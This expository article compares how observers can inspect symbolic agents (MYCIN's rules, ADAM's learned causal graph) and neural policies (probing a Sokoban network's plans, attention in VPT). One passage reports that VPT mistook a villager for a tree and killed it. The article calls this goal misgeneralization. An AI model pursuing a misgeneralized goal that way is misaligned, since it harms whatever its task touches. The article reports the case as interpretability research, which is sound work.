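# Agents with Explicit Symbolic Knowledge and Agents with Opaque Learned Policies: What an Observer Can Check in Each

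## Two kinds of agent and the claim that one is easier to inspect

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that operate web browsers are all agents. An agent's policy is the rule or function that maps its observations to its actions. Explicit agents store what they know as separate statements that a person can read, such as "the cabinet has a door". Opaque agents store it in a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose numbers a training process has adjusted until the agent performs well. They are called opaque because no part of the network is labeled with its meaning.

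Many researchers have held that explicit agents are easier to inspect because anyone who wants to know what such an agent believes can read its knowledge store. (Here, "the agent believes a door is shut" means only that its program treats the door as shut when it picks an action.) Their claim doesn't distinguish between several different things an observer might want to find out.

### A cup and a closed cabinet

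A household robot holding a cup may have to put it in a closed cabinet. Tasks like this come up in ALFWorld, a simulated home that researchers use as a benchmark. The agent there acts through eleven text commands: go to, open, close, take, put, examine, use, heat, clean, cool and slice (*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, 2026). *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fails at this kind of task. It reaches the right cabinet with the object in hand, then repeatedly tries to put the object inside without opening the door.

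An explicit agent for the task, cut to the minimum, could look like this:

- Fact: the cabinet has a door.
- Rule 1: if the robot is not at the cabinet, go to the cabinet.
- Rule 2: if the cabinet has a door and the door is shut, open the cabinet.
- Rule 3: if neither rule above applies, put the cup in the cabinet.

These four lines are a knowledge base, a store of symbolic facts and rules that a program can look up and reason from. A separate program, the executor, checks the rules in order against the current situation and carries out the first one whose condition holds. When the robot stands at the shut cabinet, rule 1 does not apply and rule 2 does, so the robot opens the door. At the next step the door is open, so the executor carries out rule 3. Without rule 2, the robot would fail just as the agent in *Kintsugi* did.

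The rule that Cao and colleagues use to repair that failure has the same form but more conditions. It selects the action OPEN when the task calls for a deposit and the agent holds the target object and stands at the goal container, which is openable and closed. They write an ordinary policy as a = π(s, g), where the action a depends on the state s and the goal g. They write their own agent's policy as a = E(K, s, g), where E is the executor and K the knowledge base, and they require every action to trace back to identifiable entries in K.

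An explicit agent can also store a causal graph, a diagram of variables with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, usually with probabilities attached. Here "door open" and "cup in hand" would each have an arrow to "cup ends up in cabinet". The graph is a world model, which is anything an agent uses to predict the consequences of actions. It contains no instructions, so the executor has to work out from it that opening the door comes first.

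A small neural network can do the same job as the rules. The one below takes two inputs: *at* is 1 if the robot is at the cabinet, *shut* is 1 if the door is shut, and each is 0 otherwise. The network computes two intermediate values, u and v, and uses them to compute a score for each action. The robot takes the action with the highest score.

```
u = max(0, 0.6·at − 0.8·shut + 0.9)
v = max(0, 0.8·at + 0.6·shut + 0.2)

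go   = −1.3u − 2.1v + 4.0
open = −0.3u + 0.9v + 0.5
put  =  1.3u − 0.3v + 0.3
```

When the robot is at the shut cabinet, both inputs are 1, so u is 0.7 and v is 1.6. The scores are −0.27 for go, 1.73 for open and 0.73 for put, so the robot opens the door. The network also picks the same action as the rules in the other three possible situations.

An observer who opens this second agent finds fifteen numbers. They stand in for policy weights, the learned numbers in a neural network that computes a policy. These were easy to choose by hand, and training would produce different ones that work as well. The inputs and outputs have descriptive names because a designer has to connect them to sensors and motors, but the intermediate values u and v don't. Each mixes the robot's position with the state of the door, and no line corresponds to "open the door first". Real policies have millions or billions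 of weights, and their inputs are often raw pixels or text rather than two simple facts.

### Most current agents are mixtures

Few agents in use today belong wholly to one kind. A common design, the hybrid agent, combines a neural network with a store of readable records. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) represents the choice of action in such an agent as a = π(x, R(M, x), g). The policy π, usually a large language model, receives the current input x, the goal g, and what a retrieval step R fetches from the memory store M.

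*MAPLE* (2026), a design for agent memory, gives the example of a user called Sarah who prefers code examples to prose. The agent can store that preference as a plain sentence, which Sarah can correct or delete. Developers may also have adapted the weights of the agent's model to Sarah's field, and the agent keeps temporary internal state that usually disappears when the session ends. According to *MAPLE*, most production systems combine these forms.

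Developers have practical reasons to keep facts outside the weights. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes knowledge in weights as fast to use but hard to inspect, attribute or delete. Du illustrates the problem by asking where exactly in the weights the user's birthday is. Readable records outside the model are the most common form of agent memory, according to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025). But Du also notes that agents sometimes ignore the records they retrieve, or use them inconsistently. An observer who reads such an agent's records learns what information was available to it, but not necessarily what it acted on.

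It therefore makes more sense to ask whether an observer can inspect each part of an agent than to ask about the whole. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois et al., 2024) makes a similar division for agents that learn from rewards, separating interpretable inputs, interpretable models of the world and its rewards, and interpretable decision-making. For the robot, the corresponding parts are perception, knowledge and choice of action. The four lines above cover only knowledge, and the simple executor covers choice. In a real robot, perception would probably depend on a neural network working from camera images. If the network reports a shut door as open, the robot pushes the cup against the door, even though the rules are still readable. In a language model that retrieves the note "open cabinets before putting things in them", the part that is hard to inspect is the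 choice of action. An observer can read the note, but the choice of what to do with it happens in the weights.

### The claim in its early forms

Brian Cantwell Smith's MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), contains the standard statement of the idea behind explicit agents, which he called the knowledge representation hypothesis. It holds that any machine that behaves intelligently contains structures that outside observers naturally read as statements of what the machine knows. However anyone interprets them, these structures also "play a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows that knowledge. Smith's example is a program that seems to know that dinosaurs were warm-blooded. According to the hypothesis, some ingredient of the program represents that fact and also causes the program to answer questions about dinosaurs'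 habitats as it does.

"Formal" means the machinery responds only to the shape of its symbols. When an interpreter for the programming language Lisp turns (+ 2 3) into 5, nothing in it connects the numeral 2 with the number two, which is why Smith thought it almost a joke that programmers call it an interpreter.

Smith attributed the hypothesis to most AI researchers of the time. He saw no reason to accept the strong version, that knowing always requires such structures, and was sceptical even of the weak version, that someone could build a machine that knows things this way. An observer can still use the two conditions as a specification. If an agent meets both, reading its store means reading what drives its behaviour.

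Behaviour alone does not show whether an agent has explicit symbolic knowledge. *Introduction to Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, a set of university course slides by Pagnucco, compares two short programs that name the colours of things. The first has a separate print instruction for snow, grass and sky. The second looks colours up in a list of facts, and works out that grass is green because grass consists of vegetation and vegetation is green. The programs give the same answers, including the wrong answer that the sky is yellow. Only the second has a knowledge base, which lets a person correct the sky's colour as a fact in its own right or reuse the facts to list everything white. However, according to the slides, building knowledge directly into specialised procedures almost always gives better performance.

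A later version of the claim compares methods of machine learning. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) describes an imaginary bank that uses an algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that the algorithm has no access to applicants' race, yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling, and in a test with ten equally qualified applicants, the algorithm accepts white applicants and rejects black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. The paper treats two alternatives as much more transparent: a decision tree (a branching series of questions that ends in a verdict) and a Bayesian network (a graph of variables linked by probabilities, closely related to the causal graph). An auditor inspecting either of these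 might discover that the algorithm was using address information as a clue to who came from poor areas.

This is a thought experiment supported by a textbook reference, and the claim is only that the simpler methods "may" let the auditor find the cause. But it does show that the distinction between explicit and opaque differs from the one between hand-written and learned, because the decision tree in the example is also learned.

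In August 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, collected many such remarks in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. The essay presents them as "one common view" and does not claim a consensus. On this view, testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, and inspecting how it works allows further checks. Logic-based systems are typically more transparent than statistical ones, but many of the most useful methods are among the least transparent. The support is mostly engineers' judgements, such as Rodvold's 1999 statement that inspecting a neural network's weights yields "little explicit information" about why it produces a given result. The essay cites no experiment in which people tried to inspect both kinds of system.

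The first of Muehlhauser's three caveats concerns scale. A logical system with 200 rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but that may not hold for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. An observer can at least query the Bayesian network about what it "believes" about X, which may be impossible with the rules. One reader of the forum version of *Transparency in safety-critical systems* objected that the query works only if some node means exactly X and the observer knows which one. Another replied that Bayesian networks handle many queries that match no single node, such as the probability of A given B. That is true, but the observer still has to know what the nodes for A and B stand for.

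The second caveat is that the categories may not predict much, since either formalism can express the same probabilistic model of the world. According to a footnote, a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no intuitive human concept is not necessarily clearer than a large neural network. The third caveat is that some of a system's transparency may come from the software people use to inspect it. Without a good search tool, for example, an observer may find very little in a large knowledge base.

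### Several properties under one word

Part of the trouble is the word "interpretable". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that it has no agreed meaning and that anyone who uses it should say which property they have in mind. Zachary Lipton separated three kinds of transparency:

- Simulatability: a person can take the model and an input and work through every calculation by hand in a reasonable time.
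- Decomposability: each input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for instance that it will arrive at a unique solution. Linear models allow such proofs, and Lipton found that modern deep learning did not.

The fifteen-number network is simulatable, because a person can do its arithmetic by hand in a few minutes, but it is not decomposable, because u and v have no particular meaning. A knowledge base with 100,000 rules could easily be decomposable but not simulatable, since each rule may be clear even when there are far too many to work through. Lipton likewise concluded that large enough rule lists and decision trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

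Lipton was writing mainly about models that make single predictions. Agents act many times in a row, and each action changes what they face next, so an observer who can follow one step by hand may still be unable to follow a whole task. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had good reason to expect it to win but could not predict its individual moves.

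A reader can misinterpret even a decomposable model. Lipton points out that a linear model may link vaccination to higher or lower flu risk depending on whether it also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. The weight on vaccination is clearly labeled in both cases, but a reader could easily mistake it for a fact about vaccines.

Three more terms help distinguish what can go wrong. Grounding is the link between an internal symbol and what it stands for in the world, such as between "shut" and doors that are shut. Accuracy is the degree to which stored knowledge is true of the world. Faithfulness is the degree to which the knowledge or reasoning an observer reads is what produces the action. The yellow sky in Pagnucco's second program is inaccurate, but it is a faithful account of why the program answers as it does. Lipton describes a game-playing system in which one model chooses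 the moves and another, trained on human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. The second model's explanations may be plausible without being faithful.

An observer might want to make the following checks on the robot with the cup, all of which are likely to be harder on a large agent than on a small one.

1. What the agent believes, for example whether it takes the door to be shut. In a knowledge base or causal graph, the observer can look the answer up or derive it. With policy weights, the usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from the network's internal activity.
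2. What its symbols mean, and whether "shut" stands for what its label suggests.
3. Whether its stored knowledge decides its actions. Observers of opaque agents sometimes read a surrogate instead, a readable model such as a decision tree fitted to imitate the agent, and then need to know how well the imitation matches.
4. Whether that knowledge is true, and how to repair it if it is false.
5. What the agent will do next, given a description of it and of its situation.
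6. What it will never do, such as push a cup against a shut door. This calls for verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the proof covers.

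## Reading beliefs from a knowledge base or causal graph

An observer can find out what an explicit agent believes by querying its store. The simplest query looks up a fact, such as whether the cabinet has a door. An observer may also ask how probable something is given some evidence, or what would follow if someone intervened. Other queries trace which rules led to a conclusion, search for contradictions, or check that the agent does not hold a certain belief. Not every store supports all of these queries. The household robot's four lines contain no probabilities, and a causal graph usually contains no if-then rules to trace.

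### Rain, a sprinkler and a wet pavement

Suppose an agent's causal graph has one arrow from "rain" to "pavement wet" and another from "sprinkler on" to "pavement wet". Three entries go with it:

- Rain has probability 0.2.
- The sprinkler is on with probability 0.3, whether or not it rains.
- The pavement is wet if it rains or the sprinkler is on, and dry otherwise.

An observer can look up the 0.2 and the 0.3, but other answers take some arithmetic. Because rain and the sprinkler are independent, the probability of each combination is the product of two entries.

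| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability | Pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | wet |
| yes | off | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | wet |
| no | on | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | wet |
| no | off | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | dry |

The pavement is wet in the first three rows, so P(wet) = 0.06 + 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.44. The store doesn't list this number, so the agent believes it only in the sense that its program will compute it whenever it needs the probability of wet pavement. Most stores imply far more than they list, so an observer who only reads the entries one by one will miss much of what the agent believes.

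Suppose the agent observes that the pavement is wet. It rains in the first two rows, which add up to 0.20, so P(rain | wet) = 0.20 / 0.44, or about 0.45. The observer can therefore see that a wet pavement more than doubles the agent's probability of rain. If the agent then detects that the sprinkler is on, the probability falls back to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.24) = 0.2, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water.

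The answer is different if someone wets the pavement with a hose. *CausalMind* (Lejeune, 2025), a master's thesis on agents that reason about causes, explains the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this. P(y | x) is the probability of y when someone observes x, and P(y | do(x)) is its probability when someone makes x happen. To compute the second, the observer deletes every arrow that points into "pavement wet", sets that variable to wet and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Nothing now connects the pavement to the rain, so P(rain | do(wet)) is still 0.2.

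This last answer shows which direction of causation the agent assumes. Suppose a second agent's graph has a single arrow from "pavement wet" to "rain". In this graph, the probability that the pavement is wet is 0.44, and the probability of rain is about 0.45 when the pavement is wet and 0 when it is dry. Both agents have the same P(wet), P(rain) and P(rain | wet). But the second agent's P(rain | do(wet)) is 0.45, so if its goal were to get rain for the garden, it would have a reason to hose the pavement. An observer could not find this mistake by asking only about observed evidence.

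An observer can also use the graph to work out what would have happened under different conditions. If it rained and the pavement got wet, the pavement would have been wet without the rain only if the sprinkler was on, which has probability 0.3. This calculation works because the third entry fixes exactly when the pavement is wet. A graph with that kind of detail is a structural causal model. In *Counterfactual Planning for Generalizable Agents’ Actions*, Fu, Ding and colleagues define such a model as a set of functions that each compute one variable from its direct causes and outside factors.

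These answers describe the agent only if its program uses the graph to choose actions and the node labeled "rain" stands for rain.

### Tracing a conclusion back to its rules

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, stored its medical knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. It worked backward from a goal, such as identifying an organism, to the rules that could settle it, and from those rules to the facts they needed. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how a doctor could question the program during and after a consultation.

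MYCIN could answer some questions, such as whether blood is normally sterile, with just a look-up. For others, it kept a record called the history tree. Each node listed a goal, the rules MYCIN had tried for it, whether each rule succeeded, and which condition failed if it didn't.

In one sample consultation, MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints rule 37. Three of the rule's conditions already hold, including that the organism is rod-shaped. If the infection also did not come from the hospital, the rule gives strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again displays the next rule up the chain, which uses the family to identify the organism. The doctor can also type HOW to see how a condition was established. For one condition MYCIN prints the number of the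 rule it used, rule 27, and for another it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

The tree also let MYCIN explain why it had not reached a conclusion. For example, when a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN looked for every rule that could have concluded streptococcus. It found only rule 33, which requires a round organism, and it had already established that this organism was a rod.

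An observer learns more from a trace like this than from a list of beliefs, because the trace shows what each belief depends on. If the doctor knows that the organism is actually round, the trace shows which conclusions to distrust.

The numbers are easier to misread. In one consultation, MYCIN listed eight candidates for the identity of one organism, including E. coli at 0.74 and Bacteroides at 0.7. These figures are "certainty factors", not probabilities of competing answers, since those two alone add up to more than 1. According to Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, the certainty factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally mix how likely a diagnosis is with how important it is to consider when choosing a treatment. An observer who reads 0.74 as a 74% probability has therefore misread the program's belief, even after finding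 the right entry.

### Finding contradictions

A person can see that "the door is shut" and "the door is open" conflict, but a program that checks the store will find the conflict only if the store also contains a rule that a door cannot be both. Clancey describes such a case in DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. Early versions could accept a chemical group as a plausible reading of the data while ruling out the broader class it belonged to. For example, they could accept an ethyl ketone as plausible but rule out ketones. The developers fixed this by organizing the groups into families, so that ruling out a family also ruled out its members.

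MYCIN could detect a related fault, circular reasoning. In one example, it did not use rule 112 to classify an organism because that rule required the organism's identity, which the program was trying to establish. It could print the whole circle of rules on request.

A causal graph, by contrast, always defines a single consistent set of beliefs if it has no loops and the probabilities for each variable add up to 1. The second rain agent's graph contains no contradiction, even though it is wrong about the weather. Searching for contradictions therefore can't replace comparing the agent's beliefs with the world. In a large knowledge base, the search may also take too long to finish.

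### Why a rule exists

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and later built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The rules turned out to be poor teaching material. One rule bars the program from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule doesn't mention bones or teeth. MYCIN could show that it had applied the rule but could not explain why the rule was right, because nobody had stored the reason.

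Clancey traces this to how MYCIN processed WHY. The program treated WHY as a request for the rule that needed the current piece of information and the goal that rule served. It had no data to answer any other kind of "why" question.

MYCIN also couldn't explain the order of its questions. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so the true answer to "why did you ask about this before that?" was often just a rule number. The order of conditions within a rule sometimes did carry medical knowledge. A rule about alcoholism and meningitis first checks that the patient is over 17, so that the program does not ask whether a small child drinks. The rule's author evidently assumed that children are not alcoholics, but an observer who searched the rules for that statement would not find it, because it is only implied by the order of the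 conditions.

MYCIN had no beliefs about teeth, so an observer who finds none in its knowledge base has read it correctly. But a knowledgeable reader may fill in the reason for a rule without noticing. A doctor who understands the tetracycline rule also knows when to break it, for instance when the infection may kill the child and discolored teeth matter much less. The stored rule has no such exception, so a doctor who assumed that MYCIN knew what the rule was for would expect more flexibility than it had.

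Developers can add reasons for the rules in a knowledge base, but only to a limited extent. Clancey wrote a program that attached explanations to MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. Such explanations have no natural stopping point, and a full account of the tetracycline rule soon involves the theory of chemical bonds. Physicians often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct, or did so slowly and tentatively. MYCIN also did not need the added text to reach its diagnoses, and the text explains the medicine rather than the program's behavior.

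Clancey also reorganized the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stored the diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts. This took many hours of work with the people who wrote the original rules, because no one had recorded the purpose of many rule conditions.

Ten years after the original article, Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalled labeling a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". The essay suggests that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. By then Clancey also found a rule's justification more useful as a design record of what had gone wrong with the previous version, and no longer considered it an objective proof that the rule was correct.

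### ADAM, an agent that learns its own graph

People wrote MYCIN's rules by hand, whereas the agent in *ADAM* (Yu and Lu, 2025) learns a causal graph by playing Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. For example, planks and sticks make a wooden pickaxe, which lets the player mine stone. ADAM has 41 actions labeled only with letters, so it has to discover what each one does. At first it can only gather logs, but new items make more actions available.

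For each new action, ADAM goes through these steps:

1. It starts a fresh copy of the game with every item it has seen so far in its inventory, takes the action, and records which items disappeared and which appeared. It repeats this several times.
2. A language model, GPT-4-turbo, reads the records and proposes which items are causes and which are effects. It might propose that making planks requires a log and a crafting table.
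3. ADAM starts the game with only the proposed causes and takes the action again. If the effect never appears, something is missing, and the language model has to make a new proposal.
4. ADAM then removes the proposed causes one at a time. Without the log, no planks appear, so the link from log to planks stays. Without the crafting table, planks still appear, so ADAM deletes that link.
5. It adds the surviving links to the overall graph.

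Steps 3 and 4 are real interventions, written do(x) in the rain example. They protect the graph from the kind of mistake the second rain agent made.

ADAM gives GPT-4-turbo the graph and the current inventory as text, and the model breaks a task, such as obtaining a diamond, into subtasks. ADAM then calls the model again to choose each action, giving it the subtasks, a record of earlier steps and a description of the screen from a second model that reads images. Yu and Lu considered planning from the graph alone but judged it worse because actions can fail or have side effects.

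Yu and Lu scored the learned graph by its structural Hamming distance from the game's true dependencies, which is the number of links one would have to add, delete or reverse to correct it. An empty graph scores 32, and ADAM's graph scored 2 ± 2. The comparison systems included the language-model agents ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, which Yu and Lu connected to ADAM's module for acting in the game. They also gave ADAM's data to the causal discovery component of CDHRL, a system that learns from rewards.

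Two simplifications had a large effect on the scores: ruling out links that run backward in time, and analyzing one action at a time.

| System | Errors without both simplifications | Errors with both |
|---|---|---|
| ADAM | 19 ± 6 | 2 ± 2 |
| Reflexion | 24 ± 9 | 4 ± 2 |
| AutoGPT | 24 ± 6 | 4 ± 2 |
| ReAct | no figure | 5 ± 2 |
| CDHRL (uses event order in both columns) | 10 ± 4 | 6 ± 2 |

Yu and Lu write that the other methods have at least 30% errors or omissions. CDHRL's 10 out of 32 fits that claim, but the worst score in the right-hand column is 6, which does not. Most of ADAM's accuracy seems to come from the simplifications, which helped every system that received them. Its experiments with removing items probably account for the rest, though the margins overlap.

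With the experiments, ADAM learned actions that collect raw materials up to 4.4 times faster than without them. Using GPT-4-turbo, it found the right links in 35 of 35 cases, both with the game's original recipes and after Yu and Lu changed them. Using Llama-2-70B, an older open model, it found 23 with the original recipes and 16 with the changed ones. After that model was trained on Minecraft recipes, the scores were 27 and 15. Yu and Lu conclude that ADAM relies mainly on the model's ability to reason from the records, and less on what the model already knows about Minecraft.

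In the game with changed recipes, only ADAM obtained diamonds, while the other agents got no further than raw iron. In the ordinary game, ADAM needed 68 steps on average to reach diamonds, or 34 when it ran its samples in parallel. A version of Voyager, a well-known Minecraft agent, needed 75 when Yu and Lu gave it the same goal. Each system had only three trials.

An outside test was less favorable. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of 67 items had exactly the right requirements in an agent's graph. ADAM's share was about 0.6 in the software Yu and Lu had used and about 0.1 in MineRL, where a weaker controller carries out the moves. The scores don't apply directly to the original ADAM, because the test used an adapted version that assumed every new item required all the resources used so far. Lee and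 colleagues also object that the original depends on items supplied in advance. That is a fair point about steps 1, 3 and 4, which all need a game that can start with any chosen inventory, and a household robot could not test its beliefs about cabinets so easily.

Yu and Lu describe ADAM as having "excellent interpretability" and cite the accuracy of its graph as evidence. But accuracy is different from interpretability, since a graph full of false links would be just as easy to read. They report no test of whether a person could use the graph to tell what ADAM believed or would do. Graph accuracy also can't be used to compare ADAM with an agent that has no graph, and Yu and Lu give Voyager no score for this reason.

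The graph still seems likely to help an observer, though nobody has measured how much. Anyone can look up which items ADAM has linked to an iron pickaxe, and each link summarizes an experiment that the observer could repeat.

### Checking that a belief is absent

Sometimes an observer wants to confirm that an agent does not believe something, for example that it has no record of a user's illness or does not know how to make a certain poison. This seems easy with an explicit store, because the observer can search for the statement and then check that the program can't derive it from other entries.

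Some executors treat a statement as false when they can't derive it, and others treat it as unknown, so an empty result can mean either. If someone deleted the fact "the cabinet has a door" from the household robot's store, the condition of rule 2 would no longer hold, and the robot would behave as though the cabinet had no door. A robot whose program distinguished "false" from "unknown" might stop and check for a door.

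The search also covers only what people chose to write down. Clancey notes that MYCIN's knowledge base never states that E. coli is a bacterium. Yet one of its rules gives E. coli as a possible cause when there is evidence that a patient has bacterial meningitis and is on steroids. The program behaves as if it contained the missing fact because the people who wrote the rule had it in mind.

The bigger problem is that an agent may hold knowledge outside the store. If a belief is missing from the store, an observer can conclude that the agent lacks it only if nothing else in the agent holds knowledge that can affect its actions. The household robot nearly meets this condition. Its executor is short enough to read in full, and the only knowledge in it is the order in which it checks the rules.

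ADAM's causal graph doesn't contain everything the agent knows. Before ADAM has tried smelting, the graph has no link from furnace to iron ingot, but the prompt that asks GPT-4-turbo to propose links already states that smelting requires a furnace. GPT-4-turbo also has its own knowledge of Minecraft. Yu and Lu tested several language models on 754 questions about how to obtain items in the game, and the GPT models did much better than the others. Because GPT-4-turbo also chooses ADAM's actions, knowledge missing from the graph can still affect what ADAM does. An observer can therefore use the graph to confirm that ADAM has recorded a link, but not to show that ADAM is unaware of one.

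In other agents with causal models, an observer can read even less. In Fu and colleagues' agent, a language model writes a new causal graph at every step and adds it to the prompt it uses to choose an action. The model infers the links without experiments like ADAM's, so the graph is closer to a note the model has written than to a complete store of its knowledge. Lejeune tried to give an agent separate causal variables for beliefs, desires and intentions, learned from text. The model failed to separate them and focused mainly on features related to actions, so there was no distinct set of beliefs to search.

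Deleting an entry doesn't remove the belief from the language model. Lee and colleagues changed the rules of a simulated Minecraft and prompted a language model to correct its beliefs after each failure. The model did no better than an agent with no way to correct its beliefs. To establish what ADAM does not believe, an observer would also have to search GPT-4-turbo's weights, which OpenAI has not released.

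## Recovering beliefs from policy weights

An opaque agent has no store of beliefs for an observer to query. Its weights stay the same from moment to moment, so an observer can't tell from them alone whether the agent currently believes the door is shut. That depends on its activations, the intermediate values the network computes from its current input, such as u and v in the fifteen-number network. An observer can measure activations, infer beliefs from the agent's choices, or try to get the agent to state them in words.

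### Probing and altering activations

Probing takes four steps:

1. Run the agent in many situations and record its activations, along with the fact of interest, such as whether the door was shut.
2. Train a probe to predict the fact from the activations. The usual choice is a linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, because a more powerful one might work out the fact for itself.
3. Test the probe in new situations, and compare it with a baseline probe that sees only the agent's raw input.
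4. Alter the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, and watch whether the agent's behavior changes to match.

In the fifteen-number network, the formula 0.6v − 0.8u + 0.6 is a perfect probe for the door, giving 1 whenever the door is shut and 0 whenever it is open. When the robot stands at the shut cabinet, u is 0.7 and v is 1.6, so the probe gives 1. To make the network represent an open door, the observer adds 0.8 to u and subtracts 0.6 from v. The scores become −0.05 for go, 0.95 for open and 1.95 for put, so the robot pushes the cup against the door, which is still shut.

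The fourth step is necessary because a network can carry information it never uses. Suppose the network also copied the door's color into a third activation, w, and none of the three scores depended on w. A probe could read the color perfectly, but changing w would not change what the robot did. The color would therefore not be one of the agent's beliefs, in the sense of something its program acts on.

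### A plan inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards, with no built-in world model or procedure for searching through moves. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board.

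Bush and colleagues guessed that the network plans square by square. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the agent does later in the game, so these probes test for expectations about the future.

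The smallest probes had 160 weights and took only the 32 activations for one square as input. Bush and colleagues trained them on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 games with different levels. Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, they used F1 scores, which penalize both false alarms and misses and have a maximum of 1. The table gives the range of scores for the four directions, from probes on the network's second layer.

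| What the probe sees | Agent's next approach | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for one square | 0.82–0.83 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Raw input for one square | 0–0.23 | 0–0.31 |
| Activations for a 3-by-3 patch | 0.86–0.87 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Raw input for a 3-by-3 patch | 0.33–0.35 | 0.40–0.42 |

The one-square baseline is weak because a single square reveals little about the rest of the board. But the gap remains large with the 3-by-3 patch, so the network probably computes the directions itself.

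The decoded directions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. They also reveal some mistakes before the agent makes them. In some levels, the agent first planned to push a box onto a target at the entrance to a corridor, which would have blocked its way to another box. When Bush and colleagues forced it to stand still for five steps, the network kept computing, extended its plan back from the far end of the corridor, and switched to a push that left the entrance clear.

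To test whether these plans affect behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route, and a movement direction to the activations for the square where the long route begins. They counted the intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally choose. For comparison, they repeated the test with random directions of similar size.

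| Layer altered | Agent walks the long way | Same, random directions | Box goes the long way | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes' directions clearly worked better than random ones, so the network does use the plans that the probes detect. But random directions often succeeded too, and their success rates varied widely, so a single successful alteration proves little unless it is compared with alterations along random directions.

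Bush and colleagues also tested the guess that the agent stores a list of its next ten actions. Probes for these actions took a whole layer as input and had 64 times as many weights, yet they did only slightly better than the baseline. An observer who had tried only this idea might have concluded that the agent had no plan. The better guess was easier to make here because the network's layout mirrors the board's, which is not true of most agents.

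### A villager mistaken for a tree

VPT is a much larger opaque agent that plays Minecraft from images of the screen and, unlike ADAM, has no causal graph to read. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined VPT as it tried to craft a diamond pickaxe, a task that takes three to ten minutes even though VPT's memory covers only six seconds. The paper measured VPT's attention, meaning how strongly the network draws on each frame in memory. VPT relied on the last four frames and a few key earlier ones, which may be how it stays on task. These measurements show which frames VPT uses, but not how it interprets them.

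In one intervention by Jucys and colleagues, a villager in brown clothes stood still under green leaves. VPT mistook the villager for a tree trunk, which Minecraft players punch to collect wood, and punched the villager to death. Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. A test like this exposes only one confusion at a time, and someone has to create or notice the right scene.

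### What behavior alone implies

An observer can sometimes infer an agent's beliefs from its actions, without looking inside it. Of the two rain agents from the previous section, one has an arrow from rain to wet pavement, and the other wrongly has the arrow reversed. Suppose an agent loses 3 points for carrying an umbrella and 10 for getting caught in the rain without one. It should then carry the umbrella when the probability of rain is above 0.3. If the agents see a wet pavement, both put the probability of rain at 0.45 and take the umbrella. If they know that someone wet the pavement with a hose, the first agent returns to 0.2 and leaves the umbrella, while the second stays at 0.45 and takes it.

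The second agent carries an umbrella it probably doesn't need, so it does worse than it could. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a general version of this in 2024 for agents that adapt to changes in their surroundings, such as the hose. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), their theorem shows that any agent that does nearly as well as possible across a whole family of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings.

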